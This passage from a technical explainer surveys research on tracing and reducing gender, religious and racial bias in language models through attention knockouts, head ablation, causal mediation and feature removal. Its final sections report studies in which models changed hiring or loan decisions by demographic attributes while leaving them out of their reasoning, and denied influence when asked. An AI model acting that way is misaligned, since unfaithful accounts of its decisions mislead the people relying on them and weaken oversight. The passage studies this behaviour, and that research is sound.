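| 9–16 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 17–24 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
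| 25–32 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Blocking attention to the term from all later tokens in layers 9 to 16 removes about three quarters of the gap. Blocking it from only the last position, even in all layers, removes less than a fifth. In this example, words such as "charity" and "applicant" pick up information about the religion in the middle layers, and the last position gets it mostly from them. The reductions in the first column add up to more than 0.80. This can happen when the effect depends on two steps in different layers, because blocking either step is enough to stop it.

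To support a general claim, the researcher repeats the procedure with several hundred prompts about different jobs and qualifications, using half of them to choose the layers and reporting the result for the other half. As matched random controls, the researcher applies the same blocks to other words in the same prompts to measure how much of the change any suppression would have caused. The report should state the formula for suppression, the value of c, the layers, the attending tokens and whether the block also applied while the model wrote its answer, because changing any of these could change the result.

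## Tracing the effect to particular heads and layers

Blocking attention to a term in a few layers at a time shows roughly which layers take in information from it. But each layer has a dozen heads or more, and a researcher may want to know which heads pass that information on and whether removing them would make the model fairer. Vig and colleagues studied this with causal mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics.

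### Total, direct and indirect effects

In their illustration, a drug for a disease gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To isolate the direct effect, one would give a patient the drug but only as much aspirin as the patient would have taken without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give as much aspirin as the patient would have taken with it.

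In a language model, the edit to the prompt plays the part of the drug. The mediator can be a neuron (a single number in one of the network's vectors), a head, or a group of either. The outcome y is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", and the total effect of the edit is

total effect = y(edited prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

When "man" replaces "nurse", y rises from 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. An edit that changed nothing would score zero. For a mediator z, the other two effects are

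direct effect = y(edited prompt, z as in the original) / y(original prompt) − 1

indirect effect = y(original prompt, z as in the edited one) / y(original prompt) − 1

Suppose the model reads "The nurse said that" while one head is forced into the state it would have had with "man", and y rises from 0.14 to 0.28. The head's indirect effect is 1, meaning that it doubles the ratio on its own. Now suppose the model reads "The man said that" with the head held in its "nurse" state, and y is 12.6. The direct effect is 89. The two effects add up to 90, while the total effect is 92.6. In a network, direct and indirect effects need not in general add up to the total, but in GPT-2 they came close when heads were the mediators.

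A few prompts with a tiny starting ratio can dominate an average of such ratios. Across 2,873 prompts about occupations, the smallest standard version of GPT-2 had an average total effect of 129 for stereotypically female occupations and 15 for male ones. A copy of the model with random weights scored 0.12, so the effect comes from training.

### Attention weights as the mediator

Vig and colleagues studied attention using WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suits the nurse and "was screaming" suits the farmer. Here y is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the edit changes "she" to "he". If the model associates nurses with women, "he" points to the farmer, so y goes up.

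The pronoun is the last word of the prompt, so only its attention to the other words can differ between the two versions. To measure a head's indirect effect, the researchers ran the "she" prompt with that head's attention weights copied from the "he" prompt.

The total effects were 0.25 for GPT-2 small and 1.05 for the largest version, far smaller than for the occupation prompts. These figures overstate the effect because the researchers had dropped the examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. Across all 160 examples, the averages were 0.115 and 0.66.

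Most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had little indirect effect, and the few strong ones were in the middle layers. A search that added whichever head increased the effect most at each step found ten heads that, when changed together, had as much effect as all 144. The first six it selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. The search skipped heads that reduce the effect, so the remaining 134 include many of these, and some of the contributions cancel out.

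The three strongest heads had different roles. Head 10 in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, such as the nurse after "she". Head 8 in the same layer attended to the words just after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 attended to the other person. Across the versions of GPT-2, the sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect, so the heads seem to work largely independently.

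In every version but the smallest, more of the total effect passed through the attention weights than around them. The rest may come from the pronoun's own vector, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely whoever it refers to. The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that generate text. For BERT, the result depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

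### Changing a weight and removing a head

A researcher can change other things in a head besides an attention weight. In the earlier calculation for "The nurse said that", "nurse" had a score of 2 in one head, the values were 0.1 for "nurse", 1 for "said", 1 for "that" and 10 for "The", and the output was 0.71. Suppose this head is in the first layer, and that "man" in place of "nurse" would have a score of 0 and a value of 2.

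| Change made while the model reads "The nurse said that" | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Attention weights copied from the "man" prompt | 1.47 |
| Values copied from the "man" prompt | 1.93 |
| Whole output copied from the "man" prompt | 1.85 |
| Head set to zero | 0 |

Vig and colleagues made the change in the second row, which alters only the attention weights. This method misses any head that attends to the same position in both prompts but passes on different information from it. A head that always attends to the previous word has the same weights whether that word is "nurse" or "man", so its indirect effect through the weights is zero even if it is the head that passes on the gender information. Copying the head's whole output from one prompt to the other would detect its effect.

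Setting a head's output to zero is a less specific test because it removes everything the head adds at every position, including grammatical information unrelated to the edit. It also replaces the head's output with one that neither prompt produces. If the prediction changes, the head contributed to it, but it may have contributed the same thing for "nurse" as for "man". Head ablation can therefore show that a model's prediction depends on a head, but showing that the head responds to the term requires comparing the two prompts.

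### Do different searches find the same heads?

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) copied whole head outputs to find which heads in GPT-2 small carry gender information to the last position of prompts like "The nurse said that". They compared three methods. In the first, causal mediation, they tested one head at a time and kept the ten with the largest indirect effects.

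Automated circuit discovery treats the network as a graph and deletes every connection whose removal doesn't change the model's preference between the pronouns. DiffMask+, the researchers' own method, learns a number between 0 and 1 for each head that sets how much of the head's output comes from the other prompt. It learns these numbers for all heads together, so unlike a ranking of single heads, it doesn't assume that each head matters independently of the rest. It is trained to produce a large change in the pronoun while using few heads and having little effect on other predictions.

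Five heads were on all three lists. Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle layers of the same model. Chintam and colleagues attribute this to the data, since WinoBias requires the model to work out who a pronoun refers to and the occupation prompts don't. The interventions also differed: one group copied attention weights and the other copied outputs. Either way, a claim about a model's "gender heads" needs to specify the prompts and the intervention used.

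Chintam and colleagues then retrained only the selected heads, on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads that none of the methods had picked. The table shows the percentage improvement over the original model. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and a negative figure means that its predictions got worse.

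| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Occupation prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −17.5 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | −16.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −17.0 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −12.6 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −44.2 |

The selected heads clearly did better than the random ones on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, but the random heads did slightly better on WinoBias. Chintam and colleagues also point out that, in earlier research on factual knowledge, locating a fact in a network did not predict where editing it would work. The success or failure of a repair is therefore limited evidence about whether the location is right.

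### Ranking heads by their gradients

Copying one head at a time takes 144 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small and 1,024 for Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. In *Bias A-head?*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) estimated every head's importance from a single forward and backward pass. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is absent, and calculated how a tiny change in m would affect a measure of bias.

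Their measure, the Sentence Encoder Association Test or SEAT, compares vectors from the last layer. For a word w such as "emotional", let s(w) be its average cosine similarity to female words minus its average similarity to male words. With X for the words stereotyped as female and Y for those stereotyped as male,

|SEAT| = |average of s over X − average of s over Y| / standard deviation of s over X and Y

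bias score of a head = ∂|SEAT| / ∂m

A positive score means that turning the head down slightly would reduce the association, and a negative score means that doing so would increase it. In BERT and GPT-2 small, most heads scored close to zero, and the few that scored much higher were spread over all the layers.

The gradient gives the slope at m = 1, which is a poor guide to the measure's value at m = 0. GPT-2's |SEAT| was 0.351. If a head had a score of 0.5, a straight line would take the measure to −0.149, but an absolute value cannot be negative. The association might instead pass zero and reappear in the opposite direction. The ranking is therefore best treated as a shortlist of heads for ablation. When Yang and colleagues masked a small set of high-scoring heads, the measured bias fell with little harm to language modelling.

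They also tested the ranking with minimal pairs such as "women are emotional" and "men are emotional". The attention between "emotional" and the gender word changed more in heads with positive scores than in heads with negative scores, and the difference was statistically significant. This confirms that the selected heads respond to gender, but not that their response affects the model's output. SEAT doesn't show that either, since it measures similarities between vectors and not what the model writes. The evidence for race is weaker because it comes from only three pairs of racial terms and ten stereotyped words, compared with 222 pairs and 84 words for gender.

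### Scaling attention in chosen layers

ATLAS works on whole layers and changes attention weights rather than head outputs. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, designed it for questions that make a model choose between two people without giving it a reason to pick either. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The bias ratio b is the probability of the model's preferred answer divided by the probability of the other, so a ratio of 1 is neutral.

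ATLAS first takes the attention weights from the last position of the prompt to the preferred person and averages them over the heads in each layer. It picks the layer with the highest average and multiplies those weights by a factor λ in every head. It lowers λ from 1 to as little as 0.01, stopping when b no longer gets closer to 1. Then it repeats the procedure for two more layers. The search starts over for every prompt.

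ATLAS multiplies the attention weight after the softmax, and its published formulas don't rescale the other weights. It therefore works like partial value zeroing at that one position and avoids the accidental increases that AtMan's multiplication can cause.

Adiga and colleagues average e^(1 − b) over prompts, which gives a score of 1 for a neutral model and 0.37 if every preferred answer is twice as likely as the other. On the religion questions in BBQ, a benchmark of such choices, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.62 for GPT-J and from 0.46 to 0.53 for LLaMA 3. The average gain over all the datasets was 0.31 for GPT-J and 0.13 for LLaMA 3. Telling GPT-J to act as a fair and unbiased judge raised its scores by at most 0.044. Perplexity rose only slightly, by an average of 0.82% in the preprint and 0.34% in the version published in 2025.

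Some improvement was almost certain, because ATLAS picks λ separately for each prompt by checking the same ratio that is then used for the score. A comparison of layers in GPT-J is better evidence. The same search reduced b more in the three top-ranked layers than in three random, middle or bottom-ranked ones. The top-ranked layers were typically in the last third of the network, where Adiga and colleagues believe the bias is concentrated.

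This result may have a less interesting explanation. To answer "the grandfather", a model has to retrieve that word from the prompt, and the layers that attend to it most are probably the ones that retrieve it. Reducing their attention to the word would make the answer less likely even if the prompt supported it. Running the same intervention on questions with a correct answer would help to distinguish the two explanations. The intervention does change the model's answers, whatever the late layers hold, since GPT-J switched to the other person in 59% of the questions about age and 26% of those about religion.

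### Masking heads that differ between two kinds of answer

DiffHeads is based on a comparison of two ways of prompting. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, requesting either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. Another language model judged answers unfair if they chose a group and fair if they declined to generalise. Step-by-step prompts produced fewer unfair answers in all eight models. Han and colleagues suggest that a small set of heads drives the unfair answers and is mostly inactive when the model reasons first.

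To find these heads, they sorted the answers into fair and unfair ones and gave each head a score for both sets:

score = average over the answer's tokens of [max(0, output of the head · reference)]²

The reference is the average vector of the first few tokens of the answer, so a head scores highly if it pushes the model towards the answer's first words. The researchers standardised the scores within each layer, selected heads that ranked near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and set those heads' outputs to zero. The table shows the percentage of unfair answers to single questions.

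| Model and prompt | No heads masked | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step by step | 22.1 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step by step | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Masking random heads changed Llama's rate of direct answers by 10 points, so a change of that size would mean little by itself. Masking the selected heads had a much larger effect, in the direction Han and colleagues predicted. When Qwen got the question in one message and the two groups in the next, its rate of direct answers still fell from 83.1% to 53.6%.

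A model can get a perfect score on these questions by refusing to answer. Han and colleagues therefore also ran BBQ, where the model has to pick the unbiased option. Unfairness fell from 13.6 to 5.5, so refusals probably don't account for the whole improvement. General ability also declined, mostly for Llama, whose accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.1% on a knowledge test and from 86.3% to 82.1% on school mathematics.

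The idea that the unfair heads lie dormant during step-by-step reasoning has weaker support. In a preliminary test on Qwen's last layer, masking these heads changed the unfairness rate by up to 17 points for direct answers and up to 60 for step-by-step ones. If the heads were dormant during reasoning, masking them should have had less effect on the step-by-step answers. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, an audit from November 2026, reproduces DiffHeads and questions what its scores identify.

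DiffHeads, like most of these methods, ranks heads separately and removes the highest-ranked ones. This can miss heads that can substitute for one another. *Attention Pruning* instead searches for whole sets of heads to switch off together. GPT-2 small has more than 700 trillion possible sets of ten, so the method trains small networks to predict how fair and how capable the model would be with a given set switched off. It uses their predictions in the search instead of running the model on each set.

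### Removing part of what a head writes

Zeroing a head also removes whatever else it does. ROBIN, which Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tested on four small models, removes only the part of the output that changes with gender. Jahan took up to 400 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ in "he" and "she", recorded the head's output at the pronoun in both, and subtracted one from the other. Each difference is a direction in which the output moves when the gender changes. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise many vectors by a few, reduces these to the four main directions. Stacked as the rows of a matrix V, they give the repair

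new output = output − VᵀV × output

If the output were (3, 4) and gender changed only the first entry, the repair would leave (0, 4), whereas zeroing would leave (0, 0).

ROBIN chooses heads by using gradients to measure how strongly the model's loss on the pronoun responds to each head's attention weights. Its score combines the average size of that response with its average square, so that both steady and occasional responses count. The score averages over the "he" and "she" versions without comparing them, so it could pick heads that help predict pronouns in general, not just those that treat the two pronouns differently.

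Jahan measured bias as the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's probabilities for the original pronoun and its opposite. The table compares zeroing 20 heads, ranked by average gradient, with ROBIN's repair of 20 heads. The language-modelling figures are perplexities, adapted to masked words for the two BERT models, and are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity before | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
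|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |

The rankings shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads, so the lower perplexity must come mainly from the gentler repair. For DistilGPT-2, ROBIN reduced the gap less but avoided more than doubling the model's perplexity.

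The drop in the gap is harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives "he" 40% and "she" 20%. If a repair cuts these to 4% and 2%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, but "he" is still twice as likely. Removing the directions that carry gender might well make a model worse at predicting either pronoun. On a second benchmark of stereotyped sentences, BERT and the two versions of GPT-2 preferred the stereotype slightly more often after the repair. Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the directions and test the result, and acknowledges that this biases the evaluation. Jahan does not claim a causal explanation or fairer behaviour in real use.

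### Where the association comes from

Attention heads move information between positions, but they don't necessarily create it. The word "nurse" doesn't specify a gender, so something in the network has to turn the occupation into an expectation of "she". In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) used causal tracing to look for that step in GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

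The researchers ran 1,000 sentences such as "The nurse is crying because" and recorded the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she". Adding random noise to the vectors of all the words shrank the gap by an average of 23 points in GPT2-XL and 35 in GPT-J. They then ran the noisy sentences again, restoring one part of the network to its original state, and measured how much of the gap came back. Restoring a single attention or feedforward part brought back very little of it, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

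The feedforward parts of the early layers stood out at the last token of the occupation, and the attention parts of the late layers stood out at the last word of the sentence. To check the role of the early feedforward parts, Cai and colleagues restored the vectors in the early layers but kept the feedforward parts in their noisy state. The early layers then lost their effect, while the effect of the late layers hardly changed. Cai and colleagues conclude that early feedforward layers add the gender to the occupation and that late attention carries it to the point where the model predicts the pronoun.

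The neuron experiments by Vig and colleagues support the same conclusion. At the position of the occupation word, the neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word vectors and the first layer. Neurons also depended on one another far more than heads did. The separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but changing them together had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons one by one would miss nearly all of the combined effect.

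Noise is cruder than swapping "nurse" for "man" because it destroys all the information in the sentence, including the signs that a pronoun comes next. Restoring a component may therefore bring back the gap by making both pronouns likely again. Cai and colleagues built a repair on their finding, and their comparison of layers in that repair is a useful second test. They rewrote one matrix in the feedforward part of each of six layers, so that an occupation would lead to equal probabilities for "he" and "she" while other words kept their effect. The table shows the gap in percentage points on occupation prompts.

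| Model | Before | Early layers edited | Middle layers edited | Late layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23.4 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| Llama-7B | 24.0 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-13B | 25.5 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 13.5 |

Early edits worked best, though for Llama-13B the middle layers did nearly as well. The poor result for late layers was to be expected, because the edit targets the position of the occupation, and by then attention has already copied much of the information needed from there. Cai and colleagues also report the sum of the two pronouns' probabilities, which guards against the problem with ROBIN's gap. For GPT-J the sum stayed at 36%, so the edit did even out the pronouns. For Llama-7B it fell from 32% to 23%, so part of the reduction in the gap comes from the model predicting either pronoun less often.

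This account can explain the disagreement about locations. In GPT-2 small, late heads stand out in tests of what brings gender to the last position, while early feedforward layers stand out in tests of what happens at the occupation. The account also implies that masking heads has a limited effect. If "Muslim" picks up an unfavourable association in an early feedforward layer, removing a late head blocks one route from that association to the answer but leaves the association in place, and another head may still pass it on in a different prompt.

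### Removing bias without removing recognition

A model that cannot tell that "she" refers to a woman might look unbiased but be of little use. Han and colleagues, like Jahan, tested their repaired models' general ability but not whether the models still recognised the groups. Chintam and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they included sentences in which a pronoun has to agree in gender with the person it refers to. Retraining the selected heads left performance on these sentences almost unchanged.

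Shan and Mueller (2025) made this the main question of *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to attach a label to each. Matching names to a race or gender tests recognition, and the model chose the expected race for 95% of names and the expected gender for 87%. Matching occupations to a race or gender tests stereotyping, since an occupation doesn't determine either. They also asked for the level of education that each occupation requires.

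The parts they removed were not heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Shan and Mueller chose 100 features per layer in one of two ways. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much a feature affects the probability of the model's answer. Correlation picks the features that tend to be active when a given group is present. They set the chosen features to zero and ran the tasks again, measuring bias by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

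KL = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / R(c)]

where P(c) is how often the model chose label c and R(c) is how often it should have. For race and gender, R gives every group an equal share.

Removing the features that attribution had identified in the gender-and-names task lowered gender bias in the occupation task by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. Removing the equivalent features for race lowered bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. Stereotyping can therefore be reduced while keeping most of the recognition, and Shan and Mueller conclude that the two depend on largely separate mechanisms.

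The reduction for gender is small. If a model calls nurses female 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. Cutting that by 6.1% corresponds to calling them female 89% of the time, and cutting it by 34.2% would correspond to 83%. Racial bias fell on average, including for engineers, developers and sheriffs, but it rose for janitors and carpenters.

Other choices of features failed. Removing those that correlated with race in the occupation task lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced the bias. Removing only the features identified by both methods kept the accuracy but could raise racial bias by more than 95%. For education, removing the features identified by correlation reduced the bias by 31%, while removing those identified by attribution increased it by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything.

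The features that attribution selected mostly responded to formal or technical language, not words for groups. Shan and Mueller suspect that the model uses such language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. If they are right, tracing the attention that a word such as "she" or "Muslim" receives would show how the model recognises the group, but could miss part of what makes it stereotype.

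## Probing long answers and written reasoning

Most of the outcomes so far were a word or two long, such as "he" or "she", "yes" or "no". A current chatbot is more likely to write several paragraphs, and many models first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Each new token can attend to the model's earlier output as well as to the prompt. Once the answer contains "she" or "the Muslim applicant", later tokens can get the attribute from there, even if attention to the term in the prompt is suppressed.

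The formula for the log-probability of a long answer shows where this happens. If the answer y has the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1))

Until the answer first reveals the attribute, each term in the sum depends on the attribute through the prompt x or through earlier wording that the attribute influenced. After that, the attribute appears explicitly in the earlier answer tokens.

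### Keeping the answer or generating a new one

One option is to keep the original answer, suppress the term in the prompt and record the new probabilities of the same tokens. This takes a single extra run and has no sampling error. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) scores its attention knockouts in this way. It averages the log-probability over the tokens of a fixed target answer and reports

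Δ% = (average after the knockout − average before) / |average before| × 100

The paper warns that the result depends on how confident the model was to begin with. A fall of 0.1 counts as 50% if the average was −0.2, but only 5% if it was −2. The plain difference is easier to interpret.

Keeping the original answer causes a problem when the researcher swaps the term instead of suppressing it. If the prompt now contains "he" and the answer still contains "she", the answer becomes unlikely merely because the pronouns clash, so the terms in the answer have to change too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses fixed rules to swap gendered words, and "black" with "white". Neighbouring words determine whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and phrases such as "White House" stay the same. The rules don't change names, and they swap words about everyone in the text,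 so a female applicant's male referee would become a woman.

The other option is to let the model write a new answer. This is closer to what a user would see, but one text can't be subtracted from another, so the researcher needs a rule that turns each text into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls this rule a scalarizer. A simple one could give 1 if the answer recommends an interview and 0 if it doesn't. Most of the scalarizers in that paper need only the text, so they also work for commercial models.

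A full knockout from the start of the prompt keeps the word "Muslim" from reaching the model, so the model can repeat it in a new answer only by guessing. With partial suppression, the model may still write "the Muslim applicant" in some answers, and it then attends to its own copy at full strength.

### One answer, several results

Suppose a model reads the earlier prompt about the accountant who volunteers for a Muslim charity and must write a short assessment ending in "yes" or "no". It writes: "The Muslim applicant has six years of experience. Weekend work may be a difficulty. Interview: no." The answer and all the numbers are invented.

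| Answer | Attention blocked to | Chance of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original kept | Nothing | 61% |
| Original kept | "Muslim" in the prompt | 58% |
| Original kept | "Muslim" in the prompt and the answer | 45% |
| 200 new answers | Nothing | 40% |
| 200 new answers | "Muslim" in the prompt | 21% |

Blocking the prompt term alone lowers the chance of "no" by 3 points, so religion would seem to matter little if this were the only test. Blocking both copies lowers it by 16 points. The answer still contains the sentence about weekend work, though, which the model might never have written about a Christian. Most new answers leave that sentence out, and the chance of "no" falls by 19 points. The last two rows start from a lower figure because they average over many answers, not all of which raise an objection. Their sampling error is about 9 points either way.

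Scoring the whole text would give yet another result. Suppose blocking the prompt term lowers the log-probability of the original answer by 5.4, and 4.8 of this comes from the word "Muslim" in the first sentence, whose probability drops from 30% to 0.25%. Nearly nine tenths of the effect then shows only that the model copied a word from the prompt. Scoring each sentence separately and leaving out the tokens that name the attribute separates this copying from any effect on the advice.

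Blocking every later mention is awkward while the model is still writing. The code has to recognise each new mention as it appears, and a list containing "Muslim" will miss "mosque" or "her faith". Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, avoid the need for a list by editing the model's vectors. They find the direction u in which the average vectors for two groups differ, and move every vector v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

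new v = v − (v · u − b) u

They do this at every position in every layer, so the edit also covers the words the model writes. In their hiring tests, it usually reduced the gap between groups to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It even worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation. But because it acts on all the clues at once, a researcher can't use it to find out which word in the prompt made the difference.

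### Suppressing one sentence of the reasoning

The attribute may also affect a decision through a sentence that doesn't name it, like the one about weekend work. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace such links between sentences, though they tested it on mathematics. They chose ten problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they generated one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

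For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every head and layer, and kept the text as it was. They then compared the model's predictions at each later token with those from the ordinary run:

effect of sentence i on sentence j = average of log KL over the tokens of j

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. In one solution, the model was calculating how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Its initial reasoning pointed to 20, and in sentence 12 it wrote that it would check. Blocking that sentence markedly affected sentence 43, which points out the conflict between 20 and the new result of 19, and sentence 66, which explains the mistake.

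Bogdan and colleagues checked the method against regeneration. They had the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, and measured how often the content of each later sentence still appeared. The two methods' results correlated positively for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and regeneration is noisy. It is still weak evidence for any single link between sentences. They also acknowledge that suppression makes the model process unfamiliar input.

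Part of the disagreement is expected when the text stays fixed. If a plan in one sentence leads to twenty lines of calculation, blocking the plan leaves the calculation available to later sentences. Similarly, blocking "She may have childcare duties" doesn't remove the doubts the model then wrote because of it. Like attention weights, KL is never negative, so in a study of bias it can't show whether the applicant gained or lost.

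The results also depend on when the model is asked for its decision. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue, planning and expressions of doubt had more effect than calculations. In the hexadecimal problem, forcing an answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model had only just begun the conversion that would lead it to 19.

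*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses a knockout to approximate the removal of a reasoning step. As with short answers, if attention is blocked only at the position that gives the answer, information can still reach it indirectly through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, reports that even punctuation can pass on a question's content. A chain of thought puts thousands of tokens that could do this between the prompt and the decision.

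If a researcher deletes a sentence and regenerates the rest, the model may make the same point again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore regenerate repeatedly and count how many interventions it takes before the content stops reappearing. If "the Muslim applicant" is deleted from the reasoning but the prompt still contains "Muslim", the word is likely to return.

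### Reasoning that leaves the attribute out

Checking the written reasoning for mentions of gender, religion or race would be much easier. Karvonen and Marks tested how well this works in hiring. They gave models real CVs under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told the models not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as Meta's description of its company culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, with the gaps favouring Black and female candidates.

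They then used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to examine the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in the conditions with significant bias. Neither method found race or gender mentioned as part of a justification. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, changed its decision with the candidate's race or gender for 63 CVs, but it also never acknowledged either in its reasoning.

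Keyword searches alone would be weak evidence. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) searched 286 samples of Claude's reasoning for words typical of particular moral theories and found such words in only 25, because Claude had paraphrased the ideas. Karvonen and Marks's result is more convincing because a language model did a second review.

Newer evidence covers more models and shows that they differ. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model proposed attributes that might affect decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers call an attribute an unverbalized bias if decisions change significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the reasoning mentions the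 attribute in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

Religion met both conditions for Claude Sonnet 4. Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debts as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. For the other six models, the procedure discarded religion because they cited it too often in their reasoning.

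Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open about such attributes. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention an attribute without admitting that it affected the decision. In the loan task, Grok noted demographic details and called them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues define citing an attribute to include such dismissals, yet call them false alarms when discussing their method's limits. Under their definition, a model could pass the test by routinely writing that race played no part.

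Their check on the method is somewhat reassuring. They instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. On a sample of real responses, the language model used to detect citations matched human readers' judgments 84% of the time.

A missing mention doesn't always mean the model left something out, because any small edit can change a borderline decision. Suppose 150 loan decisions changed in favour of the minority religion and 57 against it, a difference of 93, or about 3.7% of 2,500. If the 57 were accidents of wording, about as many of the 150 probably were too, so more than half of the changed decisions had little to do with religion. In those cases, it would be correct for the reasoning not to mention it. The share of flipped decisions without a mention therefore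 overstates how often reasoning omits a real influence, and the same applies to the 63 CVs. Accidents of wording can't explain the bias itself, because the evidence for it is the imbalance between the two directions.

Asking the model directly doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models chose between two people's proposals and had to say whether gender had influenced the choice. When the researchers swapped the genders, several models often changed their decision and still reported no influence. Two versions of Llama 3 were more likely to report an indirect influence.

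### Whether the effect passes through the reasoning

Reasoning that never mentions race might be a justification that the model adds after it has already made a decision. Race might also affect the decision through that reasoning, for example by making the model focus on a candidate's weaknesses. Macar and colleagues first tested these possibilities with hints. They gave a version of DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model finish it 100 times.

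The more sentences of a chain of thought Macar and colleagues kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rise was mostly gradual. Some rise was inevitable because every chain of thought in the test had ended in that answer. A fair comparison would need reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Across all the responses they collected, not just those selected for this test, the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices.

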